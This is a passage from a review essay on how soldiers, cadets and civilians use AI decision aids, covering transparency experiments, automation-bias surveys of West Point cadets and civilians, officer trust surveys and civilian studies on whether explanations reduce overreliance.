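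Giving the agent's reasons accounted for nearly all of the increase in how often people accepted good plans. Adding a statement of uncertainty raised acceptance by only two more points, which was not statistically significant, but it raised the share of bad plans that people rejected by a further 14 points. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty information encouraged people to question the recommendation.

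Two measures from signal detection theory help separate better judgement from a general reluctance to accept advice. If *H* is the share of good plans accepted and *F* the share of bad plans accepted, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The value of *d′* is zero for people who cannot tell good plans from bad and rises as they improve. A negative *c* means that they lean towards agreeing. Mercado's averages give a *d′* of about 0.8 for the plan alone, 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty as well. The values of *c* are −0.29, −0.34 and −0.17. Participants therefore got better at telling the plans apart, and with the fullest display they also leaned less towards agreeing. These values are rough because they use group averages instead of each person's scores.

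Mercado and colleagues found that the explanations did not measurably increase workload or response time, although participants had more to read. Chen and colleagues had expected workload to rise with the amount of information, unless the display did some of the calculation.

The trust results are harder to interpret. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, although the agent was wrong three times in eight with both. By Chen and colleagues' standard, higher trust in an equally unreliable tool does not show better calibration. Participants still made better choices with the fullest display, so a trust questionnaire would be a poor substitute for measuring how often they chose correctly.

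It probably helped that the information supporting the agent's recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. When a language model writes both a plan and the reasons for it, there is no guarantee that the reasons are accurate.

The high error rate also makes the results harder to apply to more reliable tools. Three in every eight plans were bad, and more than half of the improvement from the poorest display to the fullest came from rejecting them. If people accepted good plans and rejected bad ones at the same rates with a tool that is right 95 times in 100, the share of correct choices would rise by about 14 points, but only about a tenth of that gain would come from catching bad plans. Those rates might also change, because people who seldom see a tool fail have less reason to check it.

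### Defending a base with the agent's help

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar set of displays in a base-defence task. The first display showed a map with the vehicles and their proposed routes, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added the uncertainties in the plans. Participants performed better and calibrated their trust better with the more transparent displays, without reporting significantly more workload. This time they also took longer to decide, probably because they had more to process.

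An extra ten seconds of reading on each of ten options adds 100 seconds, which hardly matters to a staff with hours to plan but does matter to a battle manager.

In a 2016 account of this line of work, which Bhaskara reviews, the fullest display showed participants what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead. For a search, the display stated that the duration was uncertain and that the agent assumed a quick success. A similar line in the Cheyenne case would have shown the pilots that the route depended on the gap between the storms staying open.

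Participants accepted good recommendations most often with that display, but they also rated it the least usable. The 2016 account did not establish whether either difference was statistically significant. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), adding statements of uncertainty did not increase operators' trust further. Such statements should sometimes make people more cautious, so this result is not a failure.

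### A convoy, a foggy road and an hour-old report

The most useful warning about explanations comes from two experiments with a simulated convoy, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Each participant supervised three vehicles: a manned vehicle in which they were notionally riding, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Map icons marked possible events along the way, and messages from a commander confirmed whether there was any activity on the main route.

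Participants also had to answer the commander's questions, ignore messages meant for other units and watch for threats. The researchers were interested in complacency, which typically appears when people divide their attention and leave one of their tasks to imperfect automation. RoboLeader did slightly more than a planning aid, since it carried out route changes once the participant approved them.

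Each participant saw one of three kinds of message, which differed by only a few words.

| Message | Invented wording, based on the originals |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Change the convoy's route |
| With a reason | Change the convoy's route because of dense fog in the area |
| With a reason and its age | Change the convoy's route because of dense fog in the area, reported one hour ago |

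In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but none about the alternative. Those who received a reason accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than those who received only the recommendation. Those who also saw the age of the report accepted significantly more bad recommendations than the group with the reason alone, and slightly but not significantly fewer than the group with no reason.

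According to Bhaskara, the kind of message made no difference to how often people rejected good recommendations, how long they took or how much work they reported. The reason therefore made people more selective without making them more suspicious of recommendations in general. The overall improvement was less certain, because a score that combined correct acceptances with correct rejections was only marginally higher with the reason than without it. Adding the age of the report did not change the score significantly.

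The group that saw only the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances but gave the tool the lowest usability ratings and average trust score. Trust was highest in the group that also saw the age of the report. The statistical evidence for this pattern in trust is weak (*p* = 0.046), but an army that used a satisfaction survey to choose between these displays could easily pick the wrong one.

Participants who accepted a wrong recommendation in this experiment were not necessarily complacent. Wright and colleagues raise the possibility that operators sometimes follow an agent because they realise they know too little to overrule it. A participant who knew nothing about the alternative route might reasonably assume that RoboLeader had information about it. A staff officer with no training in satellites might accept a satellite option for the same reason, and telling him to be more sceptical would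 not give him the knowledge to judge it.

### When participants knew both routes

In their second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the alternative route as well as the current one. Access to the agent's reasons now had little effect on complacent acceptance. Showing the age of the report still appeared to do harm, as participants who saw it performed worse and decided faster.

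Differences between participants mattered more than in the first experiment. The researchers had tested their spatial ability, working memory, control of attention and general tendency towards complacency. They concluded that once operators know more about their surroundings, such differences may affect performance more than access to the agent's reasoning does.

Comparing the two experiments suggests why the reason lost its effect. Participants who knew about both routes rejected more of the agent's recommendations, whichever message they saw. Among those who received the reason without the report's age, the extra knowledge did not change complacency. A short reason and direct knowledge of the situation therefore seem to be partial substitutes, since either gives a person something to check the recommendation against. The groups came from separate experiments, so other differences between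 them may have contributed.

In a planning tool, the map and the intelligence behind a plan are therefore at least as important as the text that explains the plan. An officer who can see both river crossings and the known enemy positions around each may gain little from a sentence on why the software preferred one. If the software shows only the recommended crossing, the officer needs that sentence more but has less information to check it against.

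### Why more information helped in one task and hurt in the other

Displays in the two lines of research used almost the same example. Mercado and colleagues told participants that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain, as part of a display that helped them reject bad plans. Wright and colleagues told their participants that a report of fog was an hour old, and those participants accepted more bad recommendations.

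Participants could tell from the statement about speed which part of the plan to doubt. If speed was decisive for the mission, they could examine the other plan more closely. But they had to work out for themselves what the age of the report implied. After an hour the fog might have lifted, which would make the detour unnecessary, or it might have spread. Bhaskara notes that the report time did not imply that the agent was confident or doubtful, and that it seemed to create ambiguity for the operator.

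Whether people could check the added information probably mattered too. The convoy participants could compare a claim of fog on the main route with what the commander had told them about that route, but they had no similar way to check the number of hours. They also had radio messages to answer and threats to watch for, so accepting the recommendation was the easiest way to decide. This explanation fits the shorter decision times in the second experiment, but neither experiment tested it separately.

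Tools should still show the age of their data. In the earlier example of two routes in the rain, an outdated weather layer put the wrong route first, and the officer needed to know how old that layer was. A better display would connect the age to the decision. It could show that the fog report is an hour old and that the current route is ten minutes faster if the fog has cleared. The officer would then know what to ask and why the answer matters. None of these experiments tested such a display.

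Other studies found that the fullest display was not always the best. Bhaskara describes a 2015 experiment by Wright and others in which participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used the least fuel when the display gave reasons. They used significantly more when it also predicted how each choice would affect the team's remaining resources, although those predictions should have helped them save fuel.

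In a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and others, participants followed a robot as it accompanied a squad past obstacles. They were best at answering questions about its reasoning and likely future when the display included predicted outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, their answers were no longer significantly better than those of participants with simpler displays.

An earlier test with the same type of robot, reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), found even less. Forty-five college students, divided into three groups, played soldiers monitoring the robot. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw the robot's reasoning without its predictions. Boyce and colleagues present the research as showing that transparent displays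 could improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness, but their results give little support for the claim about situation awareness.

At level 3 of the model, or the top of their own scale, these experiments added quite different information. Mercado's experiment added uncertainty, the 2015 experiment added predictions, and Wright's convoy experiment added the age of a report. Asking whether the highest level of transparency helps is therefore too vague. A developer has to specify which sentence or symbol the tool will add and what the user could do differently after reading it.

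### Repeating the two-plan task

Australian researchers have since used the choice between plan A and plan B in several experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates with an average age of 20 had to choose the best unmanned vehicle for each of 200 missions. They received course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

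For each mission, the student compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily an enemy could discover them. The screen showed a weight for each criterion. Symbols on a map marked conditions such as rain, which affected the result only if they were on a vehicle's path. The software recommended one vehicle as plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The software was right in 75 per cent of the missions, and after each mission the student learned whether their own choice and the software's recommendation had been right.

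Each student did 100 missions with a simple display and 100 with a detailed one. The simple display showed how the software ranked the importance of time, fuel and discoverability. The detailed display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each, which conditions it had included and how it had calculated the scores.

The detailed display contained evidence of the software's mistakes. In an invented example where time has a weight of 80 per cent, vehicle 1 needs 12 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 14. Rain on vehicle 1's path adds four minutes, making vehicle 2 faster, but the software does not account for the rain and recommends vehicle 1. The detailed display still shows 12 minutes on the bar for vehicle 1, with no rain symbol above it. A student can find the error by comparing the graph with the map.

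Students accepted significantly more good recommendations with the detailed display, by more than half a standard deviation. They also decided faster, reported less workload and rated the software as more trustworthy and usable. But they did not reject more of the bad recommendations. Their *d′* improved because they accepted more of the good ones, and they were more inclined to agree with the software overall.

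This is fairly strong evidence against a large gain in catching errors. Each student faced 25 bad recommendations with each display, compared with three for each of Mercado's participants. The students may have decided faster because they checked less, because the graphs saved them some arithmetic, or both.

The way the errors appeared may explain part of the result. To find a missing condition, a student had to notice that a symbol was absent from one of three graphs. The green borders that the same display put around the bars of the vehicle the software rated better were much easier to see. Students also could not just reject every plan whose graph contained a mistake, because in a tenth of the missions with good advice, the researchers included a mistake that did not change which vehicle was best.

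Earlier versions of the task, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarise them, produced a similar pattern, with one result that was clearly worse.

| Experiment | Effect of more explanation on rejecting bad advice | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Rose from 55% to 81% | People accepted more good advice |
| Bhaskara and others, 2021 | Fell | People were worse at telling good advice from bad |
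| Gegoff and others, 2023 | Rose only when the tool was less reliable | People wrongly rejected less advice from the less reliable tool |
| Tatasciore and others, 2023 | Contributed less to the improvement than accepting good advice | People leaned more towards agreeing |
| Tatasciore and Loft, 2024 | Contributed less to the improvement than accepting good advice | People leaned more towards agreeing |
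| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024 | No change | People accepted more good advice and leaned more towards agreeing |

The experiment by Gegoff and others may help explain why the results vary. They told participants how reliable the tool was before each set of missions. Explanations helped people reject bad advice when they expected many errors, but not when they expected few. The researchers suggested that people may not look closely enough at an explanation when they believe the tool is reliable. Mercado's agent was wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions, more often than the software in the 2024 version, so its users had more reason to read carefully. The displays and the types of error also differed, so reliability probably doesn't account for all of the variation.

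If reliability does play a part, the reasons a tool gives may be least useful for catching bad plans when the tool is as accurate as the best one in DASH-3. They can still be worth having, because staff will wrongly reject fewer good plans.

### From vehicles to a planning staff

A vehicle operator choosing between two plans has an easier problem than a planning staff. The participants knew that one of the two plans was always better, and there was no third plan for them to overlook. The experiments therefore measured commission errors but not omission errors. A clear explanation of the best listed plan might even discourage officers from looking for one that the software missed.

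Boyce's participants and those in the 2024 Australian experiment were students, and Mercado's participants played the role of operator. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft acknowledge that novices probably differ from experts in skills and motivation, and that their task lacked the complexity and competing demands of real operations. An experienced officer might notice a false assumption that a student would miss, but might also have stopped reading the tool's reasons after seeing it succeed hundreds of times.

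Staff officers have more than 25 seconds and can argue with one another, but they rarely learn whether a plan they rejected would have worked. The Australian students received the right answer after every mission, and the detailed display still did not help them catch more errors.

### Telling people how confident the tool is

If people skim explanations, a simple label might help them decide when to look more closely. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this in the same experiment. For 67 of the 131 students, the software labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent.

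The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did use them. When the label showed that the software was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more advice, both good and bad. They did not get significantly better at telling good advice from bad, even when the detailed display gave them the means to check.

A 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter had more encouraging results. Pilots used an aid to make decisions about ice on their aircraft. Those who could see the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting all of it, as some pilots did, worked well. With two options and advice that is right 60 per cent of the time, always rejecting it would lead to the wrong choice 60 per cent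 of the time.

A staff faces a similar calculation with a different threshold. If it cannot find out what is wrong with a plan, rejecting the plan helps only when the tool is less likely to be right than the staff is to produce a plan that works. A staff whose own plans succeed 48 per cent of the time, the DASH-3 figure, would do better to accept a recommendation with a 60 per cent chance of being right than to reject it because of the label alone. The label becomes useful if it prompts someone to find the error, for example by calling the supply officer or checking the forecast.

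## Civilians and cadets judging AI advice on aircraft identity

The experiments on explanations mostly tested students and people playing operators, so they cannot show whether military people use a machine's advice differently from civilians. Two linked studies come closer to answering this, using the simpler task of deciding whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. In the later study, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, which could explain much of the difference.

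In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### Ten aircraft and an adviser

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

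Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had ten or seven seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features partly or completely hidden. After they answered, a "team member" told them whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile, and they could keep or change their answer.

The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst. Participants read either that it had been extensively tested and trained for these conditions or that this work was still under way. The researchers also randomized whether the advice was correct. In some rounds participants got no advice, and their first answer was final.

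With this design, the advice was right only about half the time, whichever description came with it. Because it was right at random, it also agreed with participants' first answers about half the time, however skilled they were. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. If nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they did so in about 46 per cent of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

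Participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when testing was still under way. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even a partly tested algorithm to do better than a partly trained human.

Most participants had little skill of their own. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, while guessing would give 2.5.

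### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. To test it, they scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. Familiarity with AI and experience using it each made up 40% of the score, and two quiz questions made up the other 20%.

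As predicted, the chance that a participant changed an answer on an AI's advice rose from 20 per cent at the lowest score to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest score, with other characteristics held constant.

The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't directly measure automation bias. A person who changes 25 per cent of the time is easier to persuade than one who changes 16 per cent of the time, but could be making better or worse decisions. Showing that the experts were better calibrated would require evidence that they followed right advice more often than wrong advice, and by a wider margin than the beginners did.

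The right-hand end of the curve is also uncertain. The 16 per cent figure matches the fitted formula's value for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the published coefficients give about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people who know nothing about AI. Few people scored near that level. The average was 0.23, and only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The rise from the bottom to the middle therefore rests on much more data than the fall at the top, which is the part that would matter to an army hoping to train its officers out of the problem.

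### Cadets and civilians compared

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets. They recruited from an international relations course that every cadet has to take, so the sample was not limited to technology enthusiasts. Of the 529 cadets they contacted, 236 completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 civilians from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

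Kahn and colleagues looked for commission errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide. Civilians changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of these trials, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. But the researchers also give adjusted probabilities of 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets for what looks like the same mistake.

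Those pairs of figures differ mainly because they cover different sets of trials, not because of the adjustment. Each of the 702 civilians did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 1,560 trials should have had AI advice, right or wrong. The lower percentage for civilians is a share of 1,592 trials, so it must include those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted figures come from 870 trials, all with wrong advice.

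| Way of counting | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% of 1,592 | 3.9% of 516 |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if these were half the total | 18% | 8% |
| Adjusted probability in Kahn and colleagues | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | 35% | 10% |

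The figures in the third row, calculated by division alone, nearly match the adjusted figures. The adjusted figures are better to quote because they measure how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

The last row estimates how often wrong advice changed a right first answer. It leaves out people whose first answer was already wrong, since an AI that agreed with them could not mislead them. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers, which were right 52 per cent of the time for civilians and 77 per cent for cadets, then wrong advice changed a right answer about one time in three among civilians and one time in ten among cadets. These figures are guesses, because time pressure probably made first answers less accurate than practice ones, but the gap between the groups is unlikely to disappear.

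The cadets did better however one counts. The adjusted result has a fairly wide margin of error because it rests on only 20 cadet errors, but the 95 per cent intervals (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians) don't overlap.

### The figures for rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 45.1 per cent of civilian trials and 44.4 per cent of cadet trials. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from incorrect advice did not make them more open to correct advice.

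These percentages can't support that conclusion. They correspond to 718 civilian trials and 229 cadet trials, and the AI should have been right in about 796 and 258. If every case was a real rejection, people in both groups must have started with the wrong answer in about nine out of ten of the trials where the AI was right. Civilians guessing at random would have been wrong in five out of ten, and the cadets were wrong in only about two out of ten in practice.

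The most likely explanation is that the count includes everyone who received right advice and did not change their answer, even if that answer was already right. Someone who answers "friendly", gets the same advice from the AI and keeps that answer has not rejected anything. Counted this way, a group that never changed an answer would score about 50 per cent, so two groups that seldom change their answers will both score between 40 and 50 per cent, whatever they think of algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but it also seems to count agreement with the AI as rejection. A usable rate would count only trials in which the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong.

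Kahn and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for how often people changed their answers at all. The summary statistics put the rate at 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets, while the discussion of the results gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. The lower figures are roughly half the higher ones, which would make sense if they counted only changes made on wrong advice, but the researchers do not explain the difference. Both pairs appear in the version dated 7 May 2026. In each pair of figures, cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as civilians did.

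Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference in either group. On the lower set of figures, civilians changed their answers 12.1 per cent of the time when an AI advised them and 11.1 per cent when a human did. For cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. This weakens the case for calling the errors automation bias, since people seem to have deferred to advice in general rather than to machines in particular.

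### "Extensively tested"

Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The young civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibration, because West Point tries to teach cadets to match their confidence in a system to its proven performance.

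It was sensible for the cadets to trust the "extensively tested" adviser more, but this could not help them because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, making both advisers equally accurate. Outside the laboratory, such a label often comes from the vendor or the office that bought the software. An officer who gives more weight to a tested planning tool is well calibrated only if the testing resembled the operation at hand. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 trial could one day be truthfully labelled "extensively tested" and still have had little testing in changing weather.

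### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say their study cannot prove it. The most serious alternative explanation is that the cadets were simply better at the task.

Suppose a person is right with probability *q* and believes the adviser is right with probability *r*. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the chance that the adviser is the one who is right is

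*r*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *r*)]

This is above one half whenever *r* is greater than *q*, so it makes sense to defer to an adviser who is better at the task than oneself. Suppose everyone expects the adviser to be right 75 per cent of the time. For the civilians, whose practice accuracy was 52 per cent, the formula gives 73 per cent, so they should change their answer. For the cadets, whose accuracy was 77 per cent, it gives 47 per cent, so they should keep theirs. Two groups with the same attitude to AI would then behave differently, and the less skilled group would follow more wrong advice without being biased.

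The researchers tried to account for this by adjusting for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five pictures are a very rough test of skill. If everyone had been guessing, the practice scores would have had a standard deviation of 0.22, and the civilians' scores had one of 0.25. Most of the variation between civilians was therefore luck, so adjusting for these scores removes only part of the effect of skill. Fifty practice pictures per person would have allowed a much better adjustment.

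The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. Women made up 57 per cent of the civilians and 28 per cent of the cadets, although the analysis adjusts for this. The cadets took the survey for course credit at the academy that would soon commission them as officers, which may have made them try harder.

The three years between the surveys also matter, because OpenAI released ChatGPT after the civilian survey, and by 2025 the cadets had had far more chance to see an AI make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI. The first point is right about identifying the aircraft in the pictures but doesn't address how people treat the AI's advice. Researchers could easily check the second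 by surveying a new sample of civilians.

The evidence that AI knowledge made the difference is weak. Cadets scored higher than civilians on background in AI, at 0.41 against 0.25, and 14 per cent of cadets answered both quiz questions correctly. But background in AI had no significant effect on following wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. The analysis looked for a straight-line effect, so it could have missed a hump-shaped one like that in the 2022 survey.

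The researchers also argue that the cadets were already further along that curve, towards good calibration, but this depends on which version of the curve one uses. The raw averages from 2022 peak at a score of around 0.2, which would put the cadets well past it. The fitted formula peaks at about 0.42, which would put them almost exactly where people are easiest to persuade. The two studies' scores aren't strictly comparable, because the later study weighted the components differently and added technical degrees.

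West Point could find out whether training works by teaching the relevant course to a random half of a class first and testing everyone before the other half takes it. Until someone does this, the fairest reading is that a group of young people with military training, more skill at the task and more knowledge of AI was harder to mislead, and that nobody knows how much each factor contributed.

### What officers say about trust

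Cadets have little experience of command. Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed much more senior officers, most of them aged 36 to 55, who were studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He asked how far they would trust AI but did not observe them using it.

In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), each officer read nine descriptions of a fictional war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied randomly in nine respects, such as the technology's purpose and precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians it harmed and who regulated it. After each one, the officer rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to values from 0 to 1. He collected the data in October 2023.

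| What the description said about the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Highest number of civilian casualties | 0.47 |

Harm to civilians affected trust the most. The highest number of casualties lowered trust by about 0.31 compared with the lowest, while maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or France also used it. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

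These answers are evidence against the idea that senior officers are naive enthusiasts, but they are much weaker evidence of what the same officers would do with a plan on the screen. The officers were told how many people the technology had killed and how precise it was. A commander deciding on a plan has to act before knowing how many people will die, and often without knowing how precise the technology is. The survey also described technologies for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection, whereas Lushenko is mainly interested in strategic decisions. He suggests that researchers who doubt whether the attitudes extend to those decisions could rewrite the scenarios around questions such as deterrence or ending a war.

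Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. Lushenko (2023) warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers may approve systems they do not trust. In the West Point data, cadets' answers to questions about attitudes to AI showed slightly more trust than civilians' (0.61 against 0.59), yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. These attitudes did not significantly predict who made the error in the combined sample, so asking officers how they feel about AI would do little to identify those at risk.

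### Israeli personnel and a copy of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, tested serving personnel on something closer to an operational decision. Its two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, used a replica of a decision-support system for choosing targets. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

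The researchers found no automation bias and call the result algorithm aversion. Their design is well suited to showing that the source of advice matters, which the aircraft experiments did not show for young civilians or cadets. However, there is no known correct answer to whether a proposed strike should be approved. If participants approved fewer strikes when the advice came from software, they may have rejected good advice, or they may have been right to want more evidence before killing people. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

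The finding is also in tension with reports from the war in Gaza. A reader commenting under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper that mentions reports of operators taking as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, an operator who approved a weak recommendation may have been following the rules of engagement, and no experiment on individual judgement would detect that. The same reader wondered whether people are more careful when observed, which is a fair question about every study in this section.

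The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations that also suggest people may disregard an AI tool, although most researchers in the field assume that people will always give some weight to what it tells them. The simulations recorded people's actual choices about lethal force instead of relying on surveys alone.

### From one aircraft to a list of plans

The cadets' 8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often a planning staff would accept a bad plan. The aircraft task had a safeguard that most planning tools lack, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and the screen reminded them of it afterwards. The airline pilots who received the computer's route unasked had no plan of their own to defend, and four in ten accepted the poor route. The tasks are too different for this comparison to prove that timing matters, but the order of events is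 a good reason to expect more errors when planners see a finished list first.

The AI's advice was also easy to check. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues used to measure errors, participants could compare an aircraft with a guide and find out for certain whether the AI was wrong. Planners have no such guide. The harder rounds, with one feature completely hidden, were more like planning because participants could not verify the advice. The researchers sensibly excluded these rounds when counting errors. In the 2022 survey, people relied on the adviser more in these rounds, changing their answers about three percentage points more often.

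The software also could not leave out a good option, since an aircraft is either friendly or hostile. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not measure omission errors because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. Even a design that fixed this would not show whether people notice that a good plan is missing from a list.

The adviser also gave no reasons, so a participant who recognises the wing tips can easily dismiss the word "hostile". A planning tool built on a language model would add a paragraph about surprise and tempo that sounds like a competent officer wrote it. These results do not show whether cadets would resist that paragraph as well as they resisted a one-word label.

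The advice was wrong about half the time and participants saw it only a few times, so they had no months-long experience of reliable advice that would lead them to stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the military, and they suggest testing teams as well. For research on mission planning, the most useful participants would be officers who have already used a reliable tool for a year.

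## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

The cadets received advice without reasons. Civilian researchers have compared advice with and without explanations on product reviews, mazes, exam problems and factual questions. Explanations usually make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. Explanations have helped people reject wrong advice mainly when checking these took less effort than solving the problem.

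Most participants did short online tasks for small payments, so the percentages don't carry over to a planning staff. But the effect of the time and effort that checking takes plausibly does, since staffs are short of time too.

### Product reviews and law-school questions

In many early studies, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it improved their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing items on which the AI did about as well as unaided people. They recruited 1,626 people through a website for paid tasks. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law-school questions.

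One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for a law-school answer.

People working alone judged 82 per cent of the beer reviews correctly. Those shown the AI's answer and confidence got 89 per cent right, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted got 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, because their effects were opposite when the advice was right and when it was wrong. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

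The explanation improved accuracy on book reviews by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge those reviews correctly unaided, so participants may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

The confidence figure helped show which answers to check. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25, so seven of its eight errors were in the less confident half. Most answers in that half were still right, so people had to read the review to tell which were wrong. Reading a review took about 17 seconds, far less than it takes to rework a doubtful plan.

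Another display in the study showed an argument for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They had a reason to doubt the AI's answer but may not have known which answer was right.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether the effort of checking could explain such results. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a path from the start to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

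| Maze and explanation | Acceptance of wrong exits |
|---|---|
| Small maze (10 × 10), highlighted path | No clear change |
| Medium maze (25 × 25), highlighted path | No clear change |
| Large maze (50 × 50), highlighted path | Fell |
| Any size, path written as "left, up, right…" | No clear change |
| Large maze, path turns blue after crossing a wall | Zero, in a test with 15 people |

The changes are relative to showing only the suggested exit. In the small maze, finding the exit was almost as easy as checking the path. In the large maze, following a coloured line took much less work than searching.

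The written directions are the most useful comparison for planning software. They contained the same information as the highlighted path, and anyone who traced them through the maze would have run into the same wall. But tracing them took so much effort that they helped no more than having no explanation. A planning tool's written description of a route may fail for the same reason, even if it is accurate.

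The zero in the last row is based on few decisions, because each of the 15 people would have seen only three wrong exits. With the blue line, they also didn't have to check the path themselves, because the software had to detect that it broke a rule. A planning tool that can detect an overloaded bridge should remove the route instead of colouring it.

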